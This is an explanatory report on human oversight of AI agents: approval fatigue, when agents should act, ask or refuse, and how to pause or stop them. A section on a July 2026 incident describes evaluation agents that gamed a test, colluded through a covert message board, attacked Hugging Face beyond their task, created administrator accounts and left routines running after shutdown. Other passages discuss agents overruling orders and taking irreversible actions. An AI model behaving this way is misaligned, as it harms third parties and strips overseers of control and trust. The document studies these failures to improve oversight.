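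One group of Yan's participants worked with a model that allowed some actions and referred the rest to them. The model referred all seven cases of overreach, along with three of the 11 actions that the task required. Participants still blocked only 53.9% of the overreach, no better than those who judged every action. If the system had blocked everything the model referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three useful actions. Seven scripted actions are too few to establish how good the model was, but the result shows that people can approve overreach that a model has correctly referred to them.

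For a rough estimate of what happens when people can overrule blocks, suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, ten of them dangerous. A classifier with the error rates of Anthropic's earlier one would block about 40 safe calls and eight dangerous ones. A person reviewing those 48 would find one dangerous call in every six, instead of one in every thousand if they reviewed them all, which should make it easier to stay alert. But if they approved 46% of the dangerous calls, as Yan's participants did with overreach, about four of the eight would run. They would also never see the two that the classifier missed.

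These experiments used invented tasks, so participants had little knowledge of their own to contribute. In real work, an administrator may know that a former employee is suing the company and that the laptop backups contain evidence. A classifier cannot take this information into account unless someone has included it in the classifier's input. The case for a human check is strongest when the person has such knowledge, and weak when they only reread the command that the classifier has already checked.

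### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time, because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who rely on agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and build up knowledge of the work, so they become less able to judge what an agent proposes. They are also under pressure to approve, because they usually want the task finished as well as checked.

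Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in training, though they do not claim to have observed it. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired people approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training on their approvals could reward agents for producing summaries that are easy to skim. People would then scrutinise the agents even less.

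The evidence for this decline is uneven. Anthropic's testers appeared to lose attention within a single session, but a person can recover from that with a rest, so it isn't evidence of a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on reduced critical thinking and vigilance, as well as initial evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Weaker connectivity during essay writing doesn't show that someone would miss a bad deletion. The coding experiment is more relevant because it measured what people could do. They lost most of their advantage once they had to work without an agent, but they had never fully learned the code, so the experiment didn't test whether experts forget what they once knew.

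Bainbridge's account suggests why a company might not notice the loss of skill for years. The first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand, so they brought skills to the job that later operators would never acquire. An administrator who spent a decade cleaning up servers can probably see why deleting the laptop backups is risky, but a successor who has only supervised the agent may not.

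Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies protect these skills in several ways:

- *Practice.* Overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. The administrator might do one clean-up a month by hand.
- *Planted errors.* The company inserts known mistakes, called canaries, into the agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. If they miss too many, they take a break, change tasks or retrain.
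- *Limits on exposure.* Enforced breaks, rotation and shared shifts stop one person from approving requests all day.
- *Separate roles.* The person who approves an action is not the one who benefits from getting it done quickly.
- *Monitoring of review.* A fall in the time people spend on each request, with no fall in approvals, may show that their attention is slipping.

Bainbridge also recommended that operators practise, either at the controls for a short period each shift or on a simulator, and concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training. Planted errors are more contentious. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if its failure rate were artificially raised to keep them alert. A company could reduce this risk by planting few errors and telling staff about the practice. In Anthropic's experiment, each of 1,053 people in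 effect faced one planted error, so a company could run much the same test on its own administrators.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring people's reviews is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to rate employees, and that a measure can stop being useful once people work to satisfy it. For example, an administrator who knows that the company times each approval can wait 30 seconds before clicking.

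One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Adaptation may be hard for these reasons, but it could still succeed. Nobody has yet followed the same overseers long enough to find out, or tested the proposed remedies together.

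### Fewer and larger decisions

If reviewers run out of attention, one solution is to ask them for fewer approvals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and present it for review as a whole. Instead of approving 300 commands, the administrator would approve a plan at the start and a list of deletions at the end.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested how to space such reviews. In a preliminary study with eight people, users who discovered an error usually traced it back through the run, corrected it and had the agent redo everything that followed. Their model therefore spaces checks to minimize the expected total time, balancing the work redone after a late check against the time users spend on frequent ones. In an experiment with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single one at the end, and tasks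 took 13.54% less time. The experiment measured efficiency and preference, so it does not show whether people would catch a rare and dangerous action.

Li and colleagues start from reliability instead. If each unit of work has a probability of at least *p* of being right, given that the earlier ones were, then *L* units are all right with a probability of at least *p*ᴸ. To keep that probability at or above a target τ, the longest stretch between checks is

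`L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋`

where the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step could take ten steps between checks if the administrator wanted a 90% chance that all of them were correct. At 99.9%, it could take 105.

The formula sets the distance between checks but doesn't account for their quality, and good spacing cannot compensate for a reviewer who approves most of the work without proper scrutiny. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent works through 100 steps at 95% reliability, with a check every 13 steps. If each check corrects 99% of the faulty stretches, the risk that at least one gets past is at most about 4%. If each corrects only 90%, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 33%.

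Reducing the number of prompts also does not guarantee that people will take the remaining ones more seriously. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them or require the assistant to ask. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Forbidding an action would have settled the matter in advance, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked about. Setting a rule may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

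Asking people to make larger decisions is therefore more promising than merely asking them to make fewer, provided that each request includes what they need to judge it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests stronger warnings or additional confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. Li and colleagues likewise call for a check before every serious irreversible action, wherever it falls in the schedule. On the company's server, the harness could let the agent list, measure and compress folders without asking for approval, but stop it for a check before it permanently deletes anything.

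The administrator would then have one decision to make and enough time to make it properly. They could ask the former employee's manager about the files, or try to restore one from the tape that supposedly holds the second copy. A failed restore would reveal a problem with the backup that they would not have found by giving 300 approvals.

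## When should an agent act, ask or refuse?

A harness can stop an agent before every permanent deletion, but nobody can write a rule for every choice the agent might need to ask about. In the remaining cases, the agent has to decide whether to go ahead, ask the administrator or leave the folder alone. Each question takes the administrator's time and attention, and people often approve an agent's mistakes when it asks. To ask well, an agent therefore needs some estimate of how useful the answer will be.

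### Why an uncertain agent should ask

The standard model of this choice began as a study of off switches. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. They then consider a machine that aims to benefit a person but is unsure what that person wants.

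In their game, a robot is considering a single action. The action has some value *U* to the person, who knows what it is. The robot has only a range of possibilities in mind. It has three options:

- *Act.* On average this is worth E[*U*], the expected value of the action given what the robot believes.
- *Do nothing.* This is worth 0.
- *Defer.* The robot proposes the action and waits. A person who judges perfectly allows it if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, so the result is *U* or 0, whichever is larger. On average this is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

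Deferring is never worse than the other two. Whatever *U* turns out to be, the larger of *U* and 0 is at least as large as each of them, so its average is at least E[*U*] and at least 0. The gain from deferring is

`E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)`

All of this gain comes from cases where the person would reverse the robot's choice. If the robot is certain the action is good, it expects the person to approve every time, so deferring and acting are worth the same. If it is certain the action is bad, deferring is worth no more than doing nothing. A robot that is certain loses nothing by asking a perfect judge, but it has a reason to avoid asking anyone who might get the answer wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what to do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of whether to press a big red button.

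### What one question is worth

Suppose the disk-space agent is considering whether to delete a folder. It believes there is a 70% chance that nobody needs the folder, in which case deleting it is worth 10, and a 30% chance that somebody does, in which case deleting it costs 20. The expected values are:

- Delete at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- Ask a perfect reviewer: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

A perfect answer would therefore be worth an interruption that cost anything up to 6. But suppose the reviewer approves 97% of good deletions and stops only 13.6% of bad ones, the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment. Asking is then worth

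`0.7 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.864 × 20 ≈ 1.6`

That is only 0.6 more than deleting the folder without asking, so asking is not worthwhile if the interruption lowers the payoff by more than 0.6. The payoffs are invented for illustration, and the 97% comes from the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code's users approve, which is not quite the same as the share of good actions they approve.

The calculation drops the assumption that the reviewer never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that, for any pattern of beliefs and errors, it needs only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the chance that the reviewer judges correctly in each case. (The printed theorem multiplies the loss by the chance that the reviewer is right about a bad action, but the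 proof correctly uses the chance that the reviewer is wrong.) Asking is better than acting when the harm the reviewer would prevent is greater than the benefit they would block by mistake. Here the reviewer prevents an average loss of 0.3 × 0.136 × 20 ≈ 0.82 and blocks an average gain of 0.7 × 0.03 × 10 = 0.21, which gives the 0.6 advantage of asking.

With this reviewer, the best choice depends on the agent's confidence. If the agent is more than about 90% sure that nobody needs the folder, it does better to delete the folder without asking, even if asking takes no time or effort. If it is less than about 64% sure, it should leave the folder alone, because the reviewer would approve too many bad deletions. Asking is best only when the agent's confidence is between those two figures. With a perfect reviewer, asking would be best unless the agent were certain.

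Asking is worth more when the reviewer makes better decisions. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw each request's history and result approved 85.8% of legitimate requests and stopped 75.8% of unsafe ones. At those rates, asking about the folder is worth about 4.6, or 3.6 more than acting. Improving what the administrator sees would therefore justify an interruption about six times as large.

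The original game does not count interruptions as a drawback. Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut itself off every time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. The robot would hardly ever do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless. They think the best robot would sometimes act without asking when it was reasonably sure, and would still shut down if told to.

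They also let the game run for more than one round. A robot told "no" to one action then has a reason to stay on, because another action might still be useful. But if the person can reply only "yes" or "shut down", the robot can't tell whether they mean "not that one" or "stop altogether". Adding a third reply, "wait", solves this in their model. The administrator needs to be able to make the same distinction, because an agent told "no" about one folder may propose the next, even if the administrator wanted the clean-up to end.

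### When the agent knows something the person does not

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that without this assumption, always deferring to the person can be a mistake, even when they reason perfectly and share the agent's goal.

Their example also involves deleting files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The agent knows whether the deletion code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

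| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, and the person cannot see which code it has, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The overall average is then 1. The pair can do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, with the person still approving only on version 2.0. The four outcomes are then +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 1.75. Acting alone on legacy code improves the result because it loses at most 1.

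The problem in this example would disappear if the agent could report which code it had when it asked. The person would then approve the two matching combinations and refuse the others, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. Partial remedies are less reliable. In some of their games, the agent defers less often under the best joint plan when the person has more information or the two can exchange a limited message.

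The agent may have read thousands of file dates on the company's server, while the administrator knows about a lawsuit. Neither can pass on everything in a one-line prompt, so the agent has to ask a question that brings out what the administrator knows, such as "Does anyone still need files from these three former employees?" instead of "Delete `laptop-backups`?"

### When the agent distrusts the answer

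*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the assumptions about how the agent reasons. The result in the original game resembles a theorem that free information can never be expected to make a decision worse. That theorem holds for an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn more, because evidence can be misleading. An agent that uses ranges of probabilities, because it lacks the information for exact ones, may also prefer not to learn more. Designers might choose either kind of agent to be cautious, but they would then lose the guarantee that it defers.

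Even an ordinary maximiser of expected value may decline to ask if the answer could be wrong. Neth imagines an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer won't match what she wants, the assistant should book without asking.

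Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. An assistant that defers must follow the answer, whereas one that only listens may act against it. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, this assistant would be willing to listen to her but would book the hotel even if she said no. An administrator should therefore check whether a refusal stops the harness from running the command or only adds a sentence to the text that the model reads.

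A high chance that Alice will like the hotel is a good reason to discount her "no" only if the assistant's estimate is sound, and the estimate may be wrong. Suppose the disk-space agent estimates a 95% chance that nobody needs the folder, when the evidence supports only 70%. Its estimate is above the 90% limit, so it deletes the folder without asking, even though asking a good reviewer would have been worth far more. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person can make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) finds a related problem when models pass hard tasks to a stronger model instead of a person. In its simulations, the method failed when the weaker model misjudged its own chance of success.

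Making every agent very unsure of itself is no solution because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, such agents would be of little use. Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that the first version of an advanced system may contain errors, so people need to be able to redirect it despite them. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the aim as obedience to shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. Obedience might depend, for instance, on one small, verified module rather than on the correctness of everything the system believes about human preferences. In the disk example, a rule in the harness comes closer to this than an instruction to the model to be careful.

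### When the action cannot be undone

The same arithmetic shows that the choice to act, ask or refuse depends heavily on whether someone can restore the folder. The table keeps the chance that nobody needs the folder at 70% and changes only the loss if somebody does. The weak reviewer is the one who stops 13.6% of bad deletions.

| Loss if somebody needs the folder | Delete at once | Ask a perfect reviewer | Ask the weak reviewer | Best choice if only the weak reviewer is available |
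|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the company can restore it) | 6.4 | 7 | 6.3 | Delete |
| 20 | 1 | 7 | 1.6 | Ask |
| 100 (the only copy of legal evidence) | −23 | 7 | −19.1 | Leave it alone |

When the company can easily restore the folder, even a perfect answer adds only 0.6, so the agent should rarely ask. When the loss would be very large, asking a good reviewer helps a lot, but asking a weak one is much worse than doing nothing. High stakes are therefore a reason to improve the review or rule out the action before relying on the agent to ask.

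The model also treats the choice as final, but an agent that leaves a folder alone today can still delete it tomorrow. Suppose the company's tape catalogue will show tomorrow whether a second copy exists, and this will settle whether the deletion is safe. Waiting is then worth 7, minus any loss from a day's delay, and it does not depend on anyone's attention. Deleting the folder now gives up that option. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) accordingly includes monitoring, deferring and deliberately refraining among an agent's choices, alongside acting and asking.

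Neth adds that a low rate of failures to defer is not very reassuring if a single failure could cause permanent harm. An agent that asks 99 times out of 100 may still destroy the only copy of someone's files the one time it doesn't ask.

### Refusing an order

In these examples, the agent was deciding what to do about its own proposal, but sometimes the proposal comes from the person. Suppose the administrator types "Delete `audit-exports`", and the agent has just found a notice there saying that a court has ordered the company to keep the folder.

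Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that an agent should sometimes decline orders. The model is the guide dog, which trainers teach to disobey unsafe commands. If a blind handler tells the dog to go forward while a car is approaching, the dog stays where it is. It can see the car when the handler cannot, and disobeying serves the handler's aim of crossing safely.

Mirsky describes five steps towards such a decision, drawn from earlier work with Peter Stone. The agent has standing objectives, such as preserving the company's legal records. It works out what the person wants now (free space) and how they plan to get it (by deleting the exports). It then checks whether the plan is consistent with both sets of objectives. If it isn't, the agent looks for a way to resolve the conflict. It might propose deleting `laptop-backups` instead, ask whether the order still applies,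 or decline.

Mirsky also grades disobedience by how much autonomy the agent has:

- *Level 0.* The agent cannot disobey, though a malfunction may look like disobedience.
- *Level 1.* It offers help or corrections that nobody requested.
- *Level 2.* It declines an instruction, like the dog that will not cross.
- *Level 3.* It takes control for a limited time, like a dog that pulls its handler away from an obstacle.
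- *Level 4.* It breaks the constraints it works under. A warehouse robot might leave its fenced area to carry explosive material away from a fire.
- *Level 5.* It rejects its mission as a whole.

A higher level does not always mean a more serious conflict with the person. One of Mirsky's examples at level 1 is a grammar checker that overrules the user by correcting a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. At level 2, a robot vacuum cleaner merely refuses to keep cleaning when a small animal is in its path.

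The case for refusal is strongest when the agent has relevant information that the person lacks. But permission to refuse also lets a mistaken agent overrule a person who is right. The administrator may know that the court lifted its order last month, while the agent has seen only the old notice. Mirsky recognises several dangers, including that someone could use an agent's ability to disobey against its own safeguards. Mirsky proposes starting with agents that fully share the person's objectives, have clear limits on their freedom, and remain under the ultimate control of human designers. The first condition assumes that much of the problem is already solved, since people especially need to be able to overrule an agent with the wrong objectives.

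Much of the disagreement is easier to settle if we separate declining to act from acting against instructions. Suppose that carrying out a harmful order does 20 units of harm, while wrongly declining a good one does 1, because the administrator has to explain or type the command by hand. Declining is then better on average if the agent's objections are right more than one time in 21, or about 5%. Now suppose the administrator has told the agent to leave a folder alone, and it deletes the folder anyway because it believes that would be best. If deleting the folder does 10 units of good when the agent is right and 20 units of harm when it is wrong, the agent would have to be right more than two thirds of the time. It would therefore be dangerous to let an agent that is right half the time overrule people, though the agent would still be useful if it could only decline.

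Declining does this little harm only if the person can still go ahead without the agent. If the agent also moved `audit-exports` out of the administrator's reach, it would be taking the decision away from them. The agent must also tell the administrator that it declined, because an administrator who thinks the folder is gone may count on disk space that isn't free. Doing nothing is sometimes harmful too, for example when a full disk is about to halt a hospital's database.

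An agent that is allowed to refuse harmful work should still obey orders to pause or stop. If it refuses to delete a folder, the server stays as it is, but if it refuses to stop deleting, it keeps changing the server against the administrator's wishes.

### Do current agents ask at the right moments?

Neth points out that nothing in a language model's design obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. The off-switch game can suggest when an agent should ask, but only tests can show when it actually asks. Anthropic's records show that Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks, but they don't show whether it asks at the right times.

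Agents seem to respond more to missing information than to the size of the possible loss. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or clearing expired files. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and whether a mistake would be contained or would spread through a shared system and be irreversible. The agents ran without approval prompts. Across the five combinations of model and harness, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted affected something they should not have or went further than necessary.

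When the instruction named its target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were correct and stayed within bounds. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were. Agents acted almost as often when the stakes were high (64.0% of runs) as when they were low (65.5%), although the off-switch calculation implies that a larger possible loss should make an uncertain agent much more reluctant to act. Two of the three models were small, so the best current agents may do better.

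Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of four folders the user meant, while a high-stakes setting signals danger without indicating what to ask. Agents explicitly refused in no more than 2.5% of runs in any combination.

Agents have particular trouble noticing restrictions that nobody mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, in 20,160 runs. Each task came in a complete version and in versions where the goal, the background information or the restrictions were ambiguous or missing. With complete instructions, agents finished the task and respected all restrictions in 76.5% of runs. When the restrictions were missing, agents finished slightly more tasks, but never while respecting all the restrictions.

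That zero is partly due to the test, which held agents to rules they had not seen. Such situations are still common. For example, an administrator may forget to mention that the legal department's folders are off limits. Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped, by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's results under complete instructions. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. Agents rarely asked about restrictions, so even perfect answers would have prevented few violations.

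A question can also come too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. A question halfway through the five-pass run on the company's server would have come while the agent was deleting `laptop-backups`.

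*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents took an irreversible step before they noticed a reason not to. Asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, some cancelled first, then discovered that no suitable seat existed and reported the problem, leaving the user with no flight. An agent that checked for seats first would have discovered this while the user still had the original booking.

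Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask on the other, which differs by a single change. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. A model's ability to hold back was largely independent of its ability to do the tasks, so an administrator cannot assume that a more capable model will be better at holding back when it should.

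How often an agent asks depends considerably on its harness. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the same small OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex but in 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit option. In *AM-Bench*, agents asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

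More questions are not necessarily better. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, scores agents on both precision, the share of their questions that address a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps they ask about. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

`2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

On a task with five gaps, an agent that asks ten questions and covers four of the gaps scores 0.53, while one that asks a single good question and guesses the rest scores 0.33. Neither agent can raise its score much by asking a lot of questions or by asking none.

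Scale AI also trained a model to improve this score, and the model asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in areas outside its training. Developers can therefore teach an agent to ask about gaps it could notice, but training on a score based on gaps does not by itself teach the agent to weigh the consequences of a wrong guess.

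## What keeps a running agent under human control, and who answers when control fails?

When an agent asks too late or not at all, a person has to step in uninvited. They can do so in five ways:

- *Pausing* holds the agent where it is, so that it can later continue from the same point.
- *Redirecting* changes the agent's goal or limits while it keeps working.
- *Overriding* replaces one of its decisions with the person's own, as when an administrator rejects a deletion.
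- *Stopping* ends the run.
- *Undoing* reverses something the agent has already done.

All of these need a working connection to whatever the person wants to change. A person can undo a reversible action even after the harm is complete, but the others require enough time to act before then. Someone who understands little about a run can still stop it if it looks alarming, but to redirect it well, they have to know what the agent has done so far, what it was about to do and why.

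### Halfway through a deletion

Suppose the disk-space agent is deleting the 260 GB in `laptop-backups` at 2 GB per second, which will take 130 seconds. Halfway through, the administrator remembers that a former employee is suing the company.

Once the harness has run the call, it is too late to override the deletion, and the administrator has to stop the running command. Typing "keep the laptop backups" won't help, because in Claude Code the message reaches the model only after the deletion has finished. Pausing the agent before its next call won't help either, because the deletion is already running. If the administrator takes ten seconds to find the session and press Escape, 150 GB are gone and 110 GB are left.

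Those 110 GB may be unusable, since a backup missing half its pieces may not restore at all. Stopping an agent helps more if the task has safe stopping points. The administrator could create some by having the agent delete one laptop's backup per command, which would also let the agent receive a typed correction sooner.

The channel has to be able to stop the command as well as the model. If the agent started the deletion as a background job on the server, ending the agent's session may leave the job running.

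If the harness had moved the folder to another disk instead of deleting it, the administrator could restore it next week, even without noticing the move in time to stop it. Making an action reversible removes most of the time pressure, but this isn't always possible, since nobody can take back an email that a customer has already read.

### What counts as real control

An administrator who can stop an agent with the Escape key may still have little control over the result. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful control, with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind.

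*Tracking* requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The disk-space agent meets this condition to the extent that it would leave `audit-exports` alone if it learned that the company must keep its records. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects.

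An agent could meet both conditions while running overnight with nobody watching. Human approval might not meet either condition if the approver reads only a one-line summary before clicking yes.

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the overseer instead. They argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only with all of the following:

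- *Causal power.* The person can change what the system does or what results from it.
- *Epistemic access.* They know enough about the system and the situation.
- *Self-control.* They can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which is harder when they are exhausted or distracted.
- *Fitting intentions.* They actually aim to do what the oversight role requires.

An administrator may have causal power over the deletion but lack the rest. They may not know that people still read the old files, may have answered 60 prompts since lunch, and may mainly want to clear the disk warning. A better stop button would improve only their causal power, which they already have.

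### The July 2026 break-in

These conditions failed together in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent tries to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Some looked for a way to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

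Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how the test's scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained the string. OpenAI's version did not check this, so agents could have passed with strings they had already worked out.

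The tracking condition failed. The instructions told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its practice program, and the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents already on the board joined in anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation, although the second had no authority to give it. Some agents refused to take part, so the models had not lost all sensitivity to what people wanted.

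People had several opportunities to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds an alert in June to the events that OpenAI and METR describe:

| Date | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet | The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the board or grasp its significance |
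| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage | It paused some evaluations, made repairs and approved a restart on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents were using a new message board | The attack on Hugging Face grew out of it |
| July 12 | Many agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators | The attack began to wind down |
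| July 13 | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents | The attack on Hugging Face ended |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations |

During the pause in early July, people had a working channel and time, but those who approved the restart did not understand what had happened. They repaired the package store without knowing what the agents had been using it for. Tracing was weak for the same reason. Some people at OpenAI had seen the warning signs and others had the authority to act on them, but the information did not reach those with authority in a form that led to action.

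The largest interruption of the attack came on July 12, when agents stopped running. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but does not know why. This may not have been an act of oversight, so the slowdown is not evidence that anyone had the attack under control.

OpenAI had causal power over the agents, since it could have shut down the evaluations at any time, but it lacked epistemic access to what they were doing. The company already used programs that scan an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is favourable because the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight. METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards.

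Using that causal power also took several days. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company stopped the evaluations first. By July 23 it had shut down the other known work involving the same family of research models, and on July 25 it ended all training and use of the main model. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version it had missed. Responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. To stop everything, a company needs a complete list of what is running and what the agents have left behind.

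This is the background-job problem on a larger scale. METR found that some agents had set up automatic routines to send information to the board after the agents had finished, so stopping an agent would not necessarily stop those routines.

OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems and Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, but some of the damage could not be undone. Agents had also copied some private data into public datasets. Deleting that data from the datasets prevents further downloads but does not remove any copies already downloaded.

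Outsiders have less evidence for judging the staff's self-control and intentions. OpenAI runs these tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need, so even staff who cared about safety had a reason to continue testing.

### How much a faster halt helps

After the incident, OpenAI announced a new policy in August 2026. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further safeguards, including a system that can halt the model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of an order. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models are trained without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

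If staff use their full 30 minutes before ordering a halt, the 35 seconds needed to carry it out make up less than 2% of the response time. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to act came about eight days after the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Being able to halt the agents instantly would have made no difference during those eight days, because nobody had ordered a halt.

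The August rule may therefore matter more than the halt system. On June 27, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty about a severe alert leads to a pause. A thirty-minute delay would still have been short enough to limit this attack, since the agents took most of 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers. The rule helps only if there is an alert and someone classifies it as severe.

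The same timings would be too slow for the disk-space agent, which can delete the whole folder in 130 seconds. If the halt took 35 seconds, the agent would delete another 70 GB even if the order came immediately. If the halt stopped only the model's output, a deletion already under way could still finish. When damage happens this fast, the company needs an automatic block or a reversible action.

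A pause should also end only for a good reason. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate case in which OpenAI paused limited internal use of a model for long tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had not captured. Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests and gave users more ability to see and control what the model was doing. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to resume.

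### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns several of these conditions into legal duties. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

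- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for signs of malfunction;
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

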